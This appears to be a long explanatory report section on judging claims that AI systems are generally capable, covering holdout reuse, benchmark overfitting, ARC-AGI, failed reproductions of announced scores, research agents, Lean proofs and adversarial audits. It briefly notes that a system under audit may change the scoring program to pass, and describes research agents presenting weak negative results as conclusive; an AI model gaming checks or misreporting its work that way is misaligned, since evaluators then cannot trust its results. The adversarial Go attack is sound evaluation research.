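### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of data that an analyst keeps back to test a model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, describe a way to use the same holdout many times. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

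1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm measures its accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the algorithm returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees with it.
3. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
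4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds a little noise to the threshold itself. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. If replacing any single test item would barely change the answers, the analyst cannot learn much about particular items and so cannot tailor a model to them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the analyst doesn't overfit to the training data too often.

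Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, on which no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. The analyst chose the 500 variables, out of 10,000, that seemed to predict the answer in both the training data and the holdout. With an ordinary holdout of 10,000 examples, the model appeared to be more than 63% accurate. Thresholdout gave an estimate that was valid to within its 4-point threshold.

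*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) also describes a simpler method called SparseValidate. The analyst asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy on the holdout reaches 80%. If the answer is nearly always the expected one, even a long series of answers reveals little about the holdout.

ARC Prize's agreement rule resembles the second step of Thresholdout, with the public tasks as the training data and the semi-private tasks as the holdout. But ARC Prize publishes both scores even when they agree, so it reveals more information than Thresholdout would. Thresholdout also assumes that both sets come from the same source and differ only by chance, which is roughly true of ARC-AGI-2 but not of the other two versions. With only 120 tasks, sampling error would be large no matter what the evaluator revealed.

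### How much overfitting happens in practice

The attack by Blum and Hardt shows what a determined contestant could do, but researchers who looked for overfitting in ordinary work have found much less than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had tested image-recognition models for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedure for choosing and labelling photographs, then ran old and recent models on the new sets.

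Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. The fall on ImageNet was too large to be chance, because a score on 10,000 photographs is accurate to about 1 point. The better models tended to lose less, and the models stayed in almost the same order, whereas repeated tuning to the old test sets should have made the most recent models lose the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

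Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder to classify. They could almost exactly restore the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest of their candidates.

Because the new sets differed in difficulty, that study could not fully isolate the effect of reuse. Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle normally splits each test set at random, using one part for the public leaderboard and the other only once, to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and final scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. It found little overfitting, with typical effects of less than 1 point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or non-random splits.

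*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes these findings as deeply surprising. Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation. If people use a test mainly to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, and ignore small changes, they are in effect following the Ladder by hand.

In a 2014 competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It placed first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also identifies some competitions with large gaps between public and final scores.

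These results are reassuring about a large test set reused in the ordinary way, but less so about a sealed bank for leading AI systems. The bank may have only 120 tasks, and very small test sets were among Kaggle's exceptions. An automated search can try many more variants than a person and follow small score changes that a person might ignore. Kaggle's contestants also never received the correct answers for the test items, whereas a commercial model's developer may receive the full tasks on its servers and can work out the answers.

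The ImageNet study also shows that a score can be misleading even without overfitting. Models scored more than 10 points lower on a careful recreation of the test, because a small change in how people selected the photographs made it harder. The 1-point margin of error did not cover this drop, because a margin of error applies only to items selected in the same way. Evaluators can rarely define that selection exactly.

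### From one kind of task to every kind

Changing the kind of task raises the question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can give precise and repeatable scores without doing so. Gevers and colleagues describe tests in which a model had to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first. Models could partly solve these tests from the wording or length of the second sentence alone. A high score on a sealed set of such items would show that a model was good at the test, but not that it could reason from one sentence to the other.

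A test may also cover less than its name suggests. Gevers and colleagues cite an analysis of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which found that 84.9% of the questions that needed geographic knowledge were about North America or Europe. Adding more questions about those regions would narrow the margin of error but would not measure a model's knowledge of Africa.

This matters a great deal for AI systems because their abilities are so uneven. A thousand sealed mathematics problems would have measured GPT-5's mathematical ability very precisely, but not its memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues scored at zero. People's abilities vary too, but their scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. A person's good result on one test therefore gives some reason to expect good results on others, but we can't assume the same for an AI system.

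Success on one family of tasks is weak evidence of success on others, even if that family is chosen at random. If an evaluator could list every family and draw ten at random, a system that did well on all ten could still fail on as many as 26% of all families, at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. Lowering that upper bound below 5% would take a random sample of 59 families with no failures. With only one family, the bound would be 95%, however many of its tasks the evaluator used.

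Even this overstates what a score can support, because no complete list of task families exists. Evaluators choose families they have thought of, can write tasks for and can score, and developers have probably prepared for many of the same ones.

A bank that covers several families also has fewer independent items than tasks. Suppose 120 tasks come equally from ten families, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The 120 tasks then give about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the interval around a score of 60% widens from ±9 points to ±18. An evaluator should therefore report results by family and count the families as well as the tasks.

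### Three versions of ARC-AGI

On the ARC-AGI benchmarks, for example, systems did well on one family of tasks and then badly on another. Chollet published the first benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems stayed below 20% until 2024. The best entry in that year's competition then reached 53.5% by further training its model on each puzzle's examples during the test.

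ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People took about five minutes on an average task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Commercial models, which were not bound by the competition's computing limits, did better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and a harness that repeatedly checked and revised its answers raised this to 54%, at about $31 per task.

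In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that every leading system scored below 1%. Anyone who had taken the rising scores on the puzzles as evidence of a general ability to handle new tasks would not have expected this. Neither earlier benchmark had tested whether a system could explore or discover a goal.

However, the fall from more than 50% to less than 1% exaggerates the difference in ability, because the benchmarks score different things. A system gets credit for a grid puzzle if it finds the answer, whereas its score for a game falls steeply the more actions it takes.

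ARC Prize also designs each version around weaknesses it has seen in current systems, which partly explains the low first scores. Those scores show that the weaknesses existed, which is enough to refute a claim that a system could learn any new task as efficiently as a person. They don't measure how common such weaknesses are across all tasks. This weakness also did not last long, as GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness six months later.

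A later high score, like the earlier ones, may come from better general abilities, practice on similar games, or both. ARC Prize plans new versions because it treats the gap between machines and people as a moving target. A system that did well on its first attempt at a new version, without preparation for that kind of task, would provide much stronger evidence of general ability than one that caught up after several months.

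### Wide use at work as evidence

Defenders of a generality claim can reply that everyday use is better evidence than a few hundred puzzles. Workers use the same model to write programs, summarise contracts, plan trips and analyse data. They bring tasks that no benchmark designer would have thought of, and their employers pay for the results. If the model succeeds at so much work, a poor score on unfamiliar games may seem unimportant.

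People use AI systems at work for many more kinds of task than any test bank covers, and developers cannot choose each day's requests. ARC Prize requires commercial APIs to have a minimum revenue partly for this reason. *ARC-AGI-3* also treats the success of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex as a sign of real progress in reasoning.

Users choose their tasks, and they soon learn what a system can do. Suppose a system succeeds 95% of the time on 30 of 100 kinds of task, and 20% of the time on the other 70. Its average across all the kinds is about 43%, but if users learn to take 90% of their requests from the 30 kinds it does well, about 88% of requests will succeed. This kind of selection will raise the success rate of any system whose users can tell where it fails. A sealed bank avoids the problem because the evaluator picks the tasks and counts every failure.

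Workers also help the system by breaking a job into parts, explaining the background, noticing mistakes and trying again. The finished work shows what the person and the system can do together, and it may be impossible to tell how much the system would have done alone. Revenue is an even less direct measure, because customers will pay for a system that makes frequent mistakes if it saves them enough time.

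A system may also be widely used because developers prepared it separately for many kinds of work. Chollet and colleagues argue that companies can reliably automate a type of task when the training data contain enough knowledge about it and a program or person can check whether an answer is right. Gathering the knowledge and building the checks costs money, so companies start where they expect the best return. A developer that did this for a thousand occupations would have a very useful system, but that would not show that the system could learn another occupation without the same preparation.

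This objection is strongest if one accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, so how a system came to do that work matters much less. Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize also have a stake in the question, because their benchmarks are more valuable if commercial success is poor evidence of generality.

Low use is weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, because the system may be able to do work that nobody has yet asked it to do. Chollet and colleagues expected in January 2026 that existing technology would need another five to ten years to spread, even within businesses. They cited a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that their AGI score does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

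A system's use at work is better evidence of its usefulness for many purposes than its score on a bank of puzzles, but worse evidence of how it would do on tasks people have not chosen to give it. A claim of generality covers those tasks too. Researchers could get much stronger evidence by drawing tasks at random from the records of many occupations, including work that nobody currently gives to AI. Outsiders would then run the system without workers' help and count every failure. OpenAI's GDPval does some of this. A full version would itself be a sealed bank, and evaluators could build it only if employers let them see confidential work.

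## Reproducing a result outside the project

Sealed items stop a developer from preparing for a test, but the score can still be wrong because of a faulty scoring program, a lucky run or an unreported setting. Other people can catch such errors by trying to reproduce the result. How many they catch depends on what they repeat, and researchers use the word "reproduction" for at least four different exercises.

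| Exercise | What outsiders need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring saved outputs | The system's answers, the items and the scoring rule | Very little, unless people have to grade the answers |
| Rerunning the system on the same items | The same version of the system, its harness and settings, and the items | Computing for one test |
| Testing the system on new items of the same kind | The system, its harness and its settings | Computing for one test, plus writing and checking the items |
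| Rebuilding the system from its description | The training data, the code and the full recipe | Computing for training, plus skilled labour |

### What each exercise can expose

Rescoring a model's saved answers can find grading mistakes, but if the problem itself was wrong, the model has to answer a corrected version. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives an example of each. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two of its hardest mathematics problems. The grading program for one was wrong, so staff regraded the models' saved answers and found that five entries had solved the problem. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%.

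An outside grader who rescores answers must also trust the developer about how they were produced. Epoch AI has graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI conducted itself. OpenAI therefore could not grade its own model generously, but an outside grader cannot tell from the answers whether there were other runs or whether somebody helped the model.

In a rerun, outsiders run the model again and collect its answers themselves. This can expose human help, an unusually lucky run or a setting that the developer left out of its report. It cannot expose contamination, because a model that memorised the answers will recall them again. It also cannot expose errors in the answer key if both runs are scored against the same key.

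Tests on new items can reveal contamination and overfitting, although a lower score may mean only that the new items are harder, as with the recreated ImageNet test. These tests also do not show why a system succeeds.

To find out how much each component contributes to a result, researchers have to rebuild the system, or at least retrain parts of it. They can then remove or replace one component at a time and measure the effect, a method called ablation. A rebuild also shows whether the published description is complete. If the rebuild fails, the reason may be a missing detail rather than a false claim. Reproducing a result does not correct flaws in the benchmark used to measure it.

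### How ARC Prize checks outside submissions

ARC Prize combines a rerun with a test on new items. Its testing policy sets out a procedure for programs that people outside the large companies have written:

1. The submitter posts a score on a community leaderboard. ARC Prize gives these entries a light review but does not verify them.
2. ARC Prize's board chooses a few extraordinary claims to check, and consults a panel of academics when it wants a second opinion.
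3. The submitter makes the whole solution public. Downloadable weights are not enough, because other people must be able to run everything.
4. ARC Prize staff review the code. Any outside code that it uses must also be public.
5. The submitter packages the solution as a notebook, a document containing code, on the competition site Kaggle. It must run with one click. The notebook may rent faster computers elsewhere, but it has to set them up automatically, using accounts that ARC Prize opens and controls.
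6. The staff replace the public tasks with semi-private ones and run the notebook once. It must finish in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run.
7. ARC Prize accepts the score if the results on the two sets of tasks are close enough, and reimburses up to $2,500 for a new verified high score.

The one-click rule keeps the submitter out of the run, so nobody can repair the program by hand halfway through or change a setting after seeing the first answers. It also protects the submitter, who might otherwise lose points because someone else installed the software badly.

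The limits on time and money keep the test practical for a small nonprofit and for anyone who wants to repeat it later. ARC Prize also set the reimbursement well below the spending limit to give submitters a reason to make their programs cheaper to run.

The policy does not limit what anyone spent to train the models in a submission, and ARC Prize does not repeat that training. A submission may also call a company's model over the internet, and it can then be rerun later only if the company still offers that model.

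### A real score with the wrong explanation

In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, announced that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had scored 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model had only 27 million parameters. Sapient attributed the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out details.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a check of both HRM's score and the explanation for it. HRM scored 32% on 100 semi-private tasks, in a run that took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. It scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

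The fall from 41% to 32% is not a sign of cheating. The public score came from 400 tasks and the new one from 100, so the 95% range for the difference would be about 10 points either way even if the two sets were equally hard. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks are also easier. ARC Prize said a badly overfitted system might have dropped to 10% or less.

The evidence for HRM's score was much stronger than the evidence that its two-module design explained the score. Researchers replaced that design with a transformer of the same size, the standard design behind language models, and changed nothing else. Even without tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of the original. HRM also used more computing than the transformer, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

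Most of the gain came from a feature that the original paper described only briefly, in which HRM feeds its draft answer back into itself and revises it. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The revisions mattered most during training. A model trained with them scored over 15 points higher than one trained without them, even when it was limited to a single pass.

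ARC Prize then trained HRM only on the puzzles in the evaluation set, leaving out 560 others, and it still reached 31%. HRM's training includes the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, though not the solutions that count towards the score. This is legitimate, but the result suggests that the model mostly learned those particular puzzles rather than a general way of solving puzzles. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code and cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data, so the run on hidden tasks required a new round of training.

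ARC Prize points out a gap in that experiment. The model trained on 400 evaluation puzzles together, so what it learned from one may have helped it with another, and there was no time to train on each puzzle separately. But the result already matters for any claim of generality. A rerun alone would have confirmed the score, and many readers would have assumed it also confirmed the brain-inspired explanation.

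### Reflection 70B

Outsiders could check HRM because they had its code from the start. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the startup OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B with less preparation. He had adapted the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and called it the best open-source model in the world.

The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found the published Reflection model did worse than the Llama model it came from. Shumer replied that the uploaded weights were accidentally a mixture of several models, and he gave a few people access to a version on a private server. That version scored better, but Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model it was testing. The weights released afterward did much worse than the private version. Users also found signs that Reflection's server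 was sometimes passing questions to Anthropic's Claude.

About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published the weights, the data, and the training and testing code. VentureBeat (2024) reports that he found that a bug in the original testing program had inflated some scores. He denied that the server had ever used Claude.

| Benchmark | Announced score | Corrected score |
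|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 89.9% | 90.9% |

The bug plausibly explains the mathematics scores. Rescoring saved outputs might have caught it in a day, if anyone had published them. The bug does not explain why the first public weights did so badly, or what was running on the private server. One sceptic pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that fitted the story.

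Anyone can use the released files to test the model as it stood in October, but those tests can't show whether the same model produced the September scores. If Shumer had published a hash of the weights with his announcement, outsiders could at least have confirmed that the later files were the ones he had at the time.

### What blocks reproduction of closed models

Outsiders who test a commercial model through an API cannot compare its weights, and the company may change the model between tests. In December 2024, for example, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and confirmed scores of 76%, and 88% with much more computing. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

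OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. Both pairs of scores were therefore correct, but they belonged to two systems with nearly the same name. A customer who bought access to the released model because of the preview's scores would have been misled, even though the outside test was conducted honestly.

Price was an obstacle too. Willison notes in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the preview's cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public tasks, and that the stronger one used about 172 times as much computing. If the cost rose in proportion, one run at the stronger setting would have cost more than $1.1 million. ARC Prize's test of the released model at its highest setting cost over $50,000 and still left more than half the tasks without a result because of timeouts, according to a message from its co-founder Mike Knoop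 quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*.

Random variation between runs makes it harder to tell whether a reproduction has failed. Suppose a system always solves 40 of 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. It averages 50%, but two runs on the same tasks could come out 6 points apart. A developer and an evaluator who each report one run may therefore disagree even though neither made a mistake.

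Outsiders cannot rebuild a leading closed model, because its developer keeps the data and the training recipe secret, and very few organisations could pay for the training run even with both. They can sometimes try a published method on a small model, but the result may not hold for a large one. A developer's account of why its best model is capable, such as a claim that a new training method gave it general reasoning, therefore gets none of the scrutiny that HRM's architecture received.

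### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Hidden settings probably caused the best-known gap between an announced score and an independent one. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath's problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 and measured about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

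Chance is not a good explanation, since the gap is about four standard errors. Epoch AI offered three others: OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, it may have let the model compute for longer, or the difference may come from the problems, since OpenAI used a set of 180 and Epoch AI a later set of 290. OpenAI may also have tested a preview of the model while Epoch AI tested the released version, a difference that explains the ARC-AGI scores.

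A score of 25% on 180 problems means that o3 solved 45. If all 180 were among the later 290, and o3 could solve none of the additional ones, its score would have fallen to about 16%, still well above 10%. Unless Epoch AI had replaced many of the old problems, something besides the change of problems must have contributed to the lower score.

Elliot Glazer, who worked on FrontierMath, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's later measurement agrees with the lower score. On this reading, Epoch reproduced the ordinary result but not the headline one, because outsiders did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score. Glazer suggested that OpenAI had used some mixture of heavy computing, tools, a special harness and majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer.

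The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, with OpenAI reporting 32% and Epoch AI measuring 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying, "We lack full insight into their methods."

People outside OpenAI could not reproduce its higher score. That doesn't show the score was false, but it was a good reason to give the lower score more weight when judging the product. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records corrections to the benchmark, so tests on the current version can no longer settle the matter.

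### When the outside setup may be the weaker one

Developers can object, sometimes rightly, that an outside setup underrated their system, as in the first run by Opoku and Banahene. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit on the length of a model's work tenfold because more and more models were reaching it. The old limit had probably made some earlier scores too low.

Technical failures can have the same effect. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on 48 of its hardest problems in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of them. Epoch AI generally counted such problems as wrong, and it published a score of 2%, or one problem solved. If the model had solved all eight, the score would have been 19%. That is very unlikely, but readers can calculate the range only because Epoch AI published the number of errors.

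The best answer to the objection is to run two setups and publish both results. In one, the evaluator controls the run but uses the harness and settings the developer recommends. In the other, the evaluator uses the same plain harness for every company's models. ARC Prize now does this on ARC-AGI-3 and labels the scores separately.

| Developer's setup, run by outsiders | Common setup | What follows |
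|---|---|---|
| Matches the claim | Matches the claim | The score does not depend on a special harness |
| Matches the claim | Falls short | The claim holds for the model with that harness, and the gap estimates how much the harness adds |
| Falls short | Falls short | The claim has failed under the developer's own conditions |
| Not available | Falls short | The claim is unconfirmed, and nobody outside can tell a weak setup from a wrong claim |

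OpenAI's higher FrontierMath score belongs in the last row. The developer can move a claim out of that row by disclosing its setup, so it has little reason to complain if it doesn't.

For each setup, a useful report states the exact model version and date, the prompts and tools, the limits on time and money, the number of runs and how much they varied, and how many attempts failed for technical reasons. To support a claim of generality, the developer must also fix its recommended setup before the test and include nothing that suits only the tasks being tested, because otherwise part of the score reflects the engineers' work on the harness.

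### Can AI agents do research?

Weak setups are hardest to avoid when the task takes days and has no answer key. Developers and forecasters increasingly claim that AI agents can do AI research, and some developers have sent papers written by their systems to academic reviewers. One team submitted three such papers to a workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold.

Acceptance by reviewers reproduces poorly. NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

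*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were unpublished, so the agents could not find the results online. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional money for experiments on rented computers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

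One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as conclusive. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

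The setup may have been too weak. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenClaw, a general harness that works with any company's models. A bug in it kept crashing the agents' sessions, 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. So they repeated one of the questions with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, which its developer built for it. This agent found better data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution.

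The second run makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the poor results. But it was a single run on one question, and the researchers put less work into preparing it. The budget is a less convincing explanation for the first two agents' results, because they left more than half of their money for model calls unspent. Fable 5 might have done better, but the researchers could not test it fairly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

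Human grading adds a difficulty that a mathematics benchmark does not have. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several members of the core team were publicly sceptical that AI was about to improve itself rapidly, and they invite other experts to judge the papers again. For now, outsiders can judge only one of the two papers, because the human paper on the other question is unpublished and the agent's work on it is private.

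Results from two questions can't show how often agents would fail across AI research, but they are evidence against the claim that agents could already be trusted with a whole project of this kind. The same group has also found that agents are far better at reproducing published research than they were two years ago, which could make outside checks cheaper wherever developers publish their code.

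### Proofs that a computer can check

Some mathematical results need no rerun. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Lean's small central program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and what the proof has already established. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a reader does not have to trust the author.

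Anyone with the file can repeat the check, usually on an ordinary computer. The reader still has some work to do:

- Compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language. A wrong definition can turn a famous problem into a trivial one, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.
- Make sure that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and it can list every axiom that a theorem relies on, which reveals both gaps and unusual assumptions.
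- Run the check on a clean copy of Lean, and preferably with a second checking program as well, in case the first has a bug or the file interferes with it.

The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so this takes far less effort than refereeing the whole argument. It would have helped greatly in the first round of First Proof, where some of the written proofs were nearly impossible to check.

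The same distinction applies to the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. If a manuscript comes with a complete Lean proof of its main theorem, readers can run the check themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's word. If it has only an ordinary written proof, its acceptance depends on whether specialists read it and agree, as with a proof written by a person.

A Lean proof is convincing because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found. The theorem is true even if the system saw a similar argument in training, a mathematician supplied the main idea, or the developer tried a thousand times. But each of these facts matters a great deal to a claim of generality, because that claim is about the system.

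Suppose a developer runs its system on 10,000 open problems and publishes 100 proofs, all of which pass the check. Another developer's system attempts 120 problems and also proves 100. Readers see 100 correct proofs in both cases, although the first system succeeded 1% of the time and the second 83%. The proofs show that each developer's method, including any human help, can produce such results. To learn how reliably each system does so by itself, outsiders would have to choose the problems, run the system and count the failures.

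Even a high success rate would cover only work that a program can check. A developer can train a system on mathematics by letting it attempt millions of problems and rewarding every proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. No such checker exists for deciding whether an experiment is worth running or when to abandon a failing idea, the decisions that the research agents got wrong.

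## Adversarial audit: searching for failures that refute the claim

Adversarial auditors look for tasks that the claim covers but the system cannot do, whereas outsiders who reproduce a result check a success that the developer has already reported. A single repeatable failure is enough to refute the claim that a system can do every task of some kind, even though no number of successes could prove it.

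Successes only put a likely upper limit on how often a system fails. A system that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 random tasks in a row. After 300 straight successes, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%, but only for tasks drawn in the same way. A system that fails on one task in a thousand would pass all 300 about 74% of the time, and someone who knew which tasks those were could make it fail every time.

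Developers seldom claim that a system can do everything, so the wording of the claim determines which failures count.

| What the developer claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The system can do every task of a certain kind | One task of that kind that it repeatedly fails |
| It can do any mental task that most adults can do | One kind of mental task that most adults can do and it repeatedly fails |
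| It succeeds on at least 90% of tasks | A failure rate clearly above 10% on a random sample |
| It is "generally capable" | Nothing, until the developer says more |

Searching for failures can refute the first two claims but not the third, because an auditor who picks tasks for their difficulty will find failures whatever the overall failure rate is.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of a generality claim can proceed in seven steps:

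1. The auditor and the developer write down the exact claim and what would count against it. They might agree, for example, that the claim fails if the system gets at least half the cases wrong in some kind of task that at least 80% of adults can do.
2. They agree on access, including the version of the system, the harness, the number of queries and the records that the auditor will see.
3. The auditor searches for failures and logs every attempt, including those that find nothing.
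4. The auditor writes new cases of each kind that the system failed, and runs the system on them several times.
5. People who have never seen the tasks try the same cases, with the same instructions.
6. The developer sees the failures and replies. It may argue that a task is faulty or that the settings held the system back.
7. The auditor publishes the claim, the criteria, the log, the confirmed failures and the reply.

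The fourth step is necessary because luck can mislead an auditor as easily as it misleads a developer who picks the best of many variants. If a system solves 90% of tasks of every kind and an auditor tries five tasks of each of 400 kinds, the system will probably fail at least three of the five on three or four kinds by chance. The chance that it then fails at least half of 20 new tasks of one of those kinds is about 1 in 140,000.

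The test on people also has to include enough of them. If eight out of ten people solve a task, the true share of people who can solve it could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

### Where auditors look

An auditor can take tasks the system has solved and change them in ways that should not trouble anyone who understood them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates coloured-grid puzzles similar to those of ARC-AGI-1. Each of their 1,600 puzzles has three worked examples and ten test grids that follow the same rule. They tested eight openly available reasoning models and two smaller systems they trained themselves. The best average was 63% of test grids, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

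A model with an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles, so the best models had probably inferred some of the rules. But a model that had inferred every rule and made errors on 5% of grids would get all ten right on 60% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also found that 6.2% of the puzzles they first generated were inconsistent or ambiguous, and corrected them. Without that check, an auditor would have counted some errors in the puzzles as failures by the models.

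An auditor can also ask a model to use the same rule in a different way. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, five further tasks on each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its score on the ordinary task. On 50 new, unpublished puzzles, the models passed all five tasks on 1% to 8%.

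Part of that drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. Results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both, so the result changed for 81 puzzles. An auditor who reported every failure from one run would have included many that did not recur in the other.

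The study has no human baseline for the five tasks. Two or three team members tried the ordinary version of each new puzzle, and Beger, Yi and Mitchell kept the puzzle if at least one tester succeeded. The low scores therefore show that the models use these rules unreliably, but they don't show that people would do better.

Auditors also look for tasks that most people find easy, since a developer who claims human-level ability can hardly excuse a failure on one. They can also lengthen a task or move it to a less familiar setting. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 10-step task without an error 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. People can notice and correct many of their mistakes, and auditors can use long tasks to test whether the system can too.

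The final answer may also not show how the system reached it. An auditor who reads the record of a run may find that the system copied the answer, changed the scoring program or guessed. To check for undisclosed human help, the auditor can test at unannounced times, compare response times, and run the system on a computer that the developer's staff cannot access.

### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

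KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from the moves it made itself. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights.

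The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. This could be dismissed as a technicality, and when Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play far better than any human. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often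 until one move before it lost the ring.

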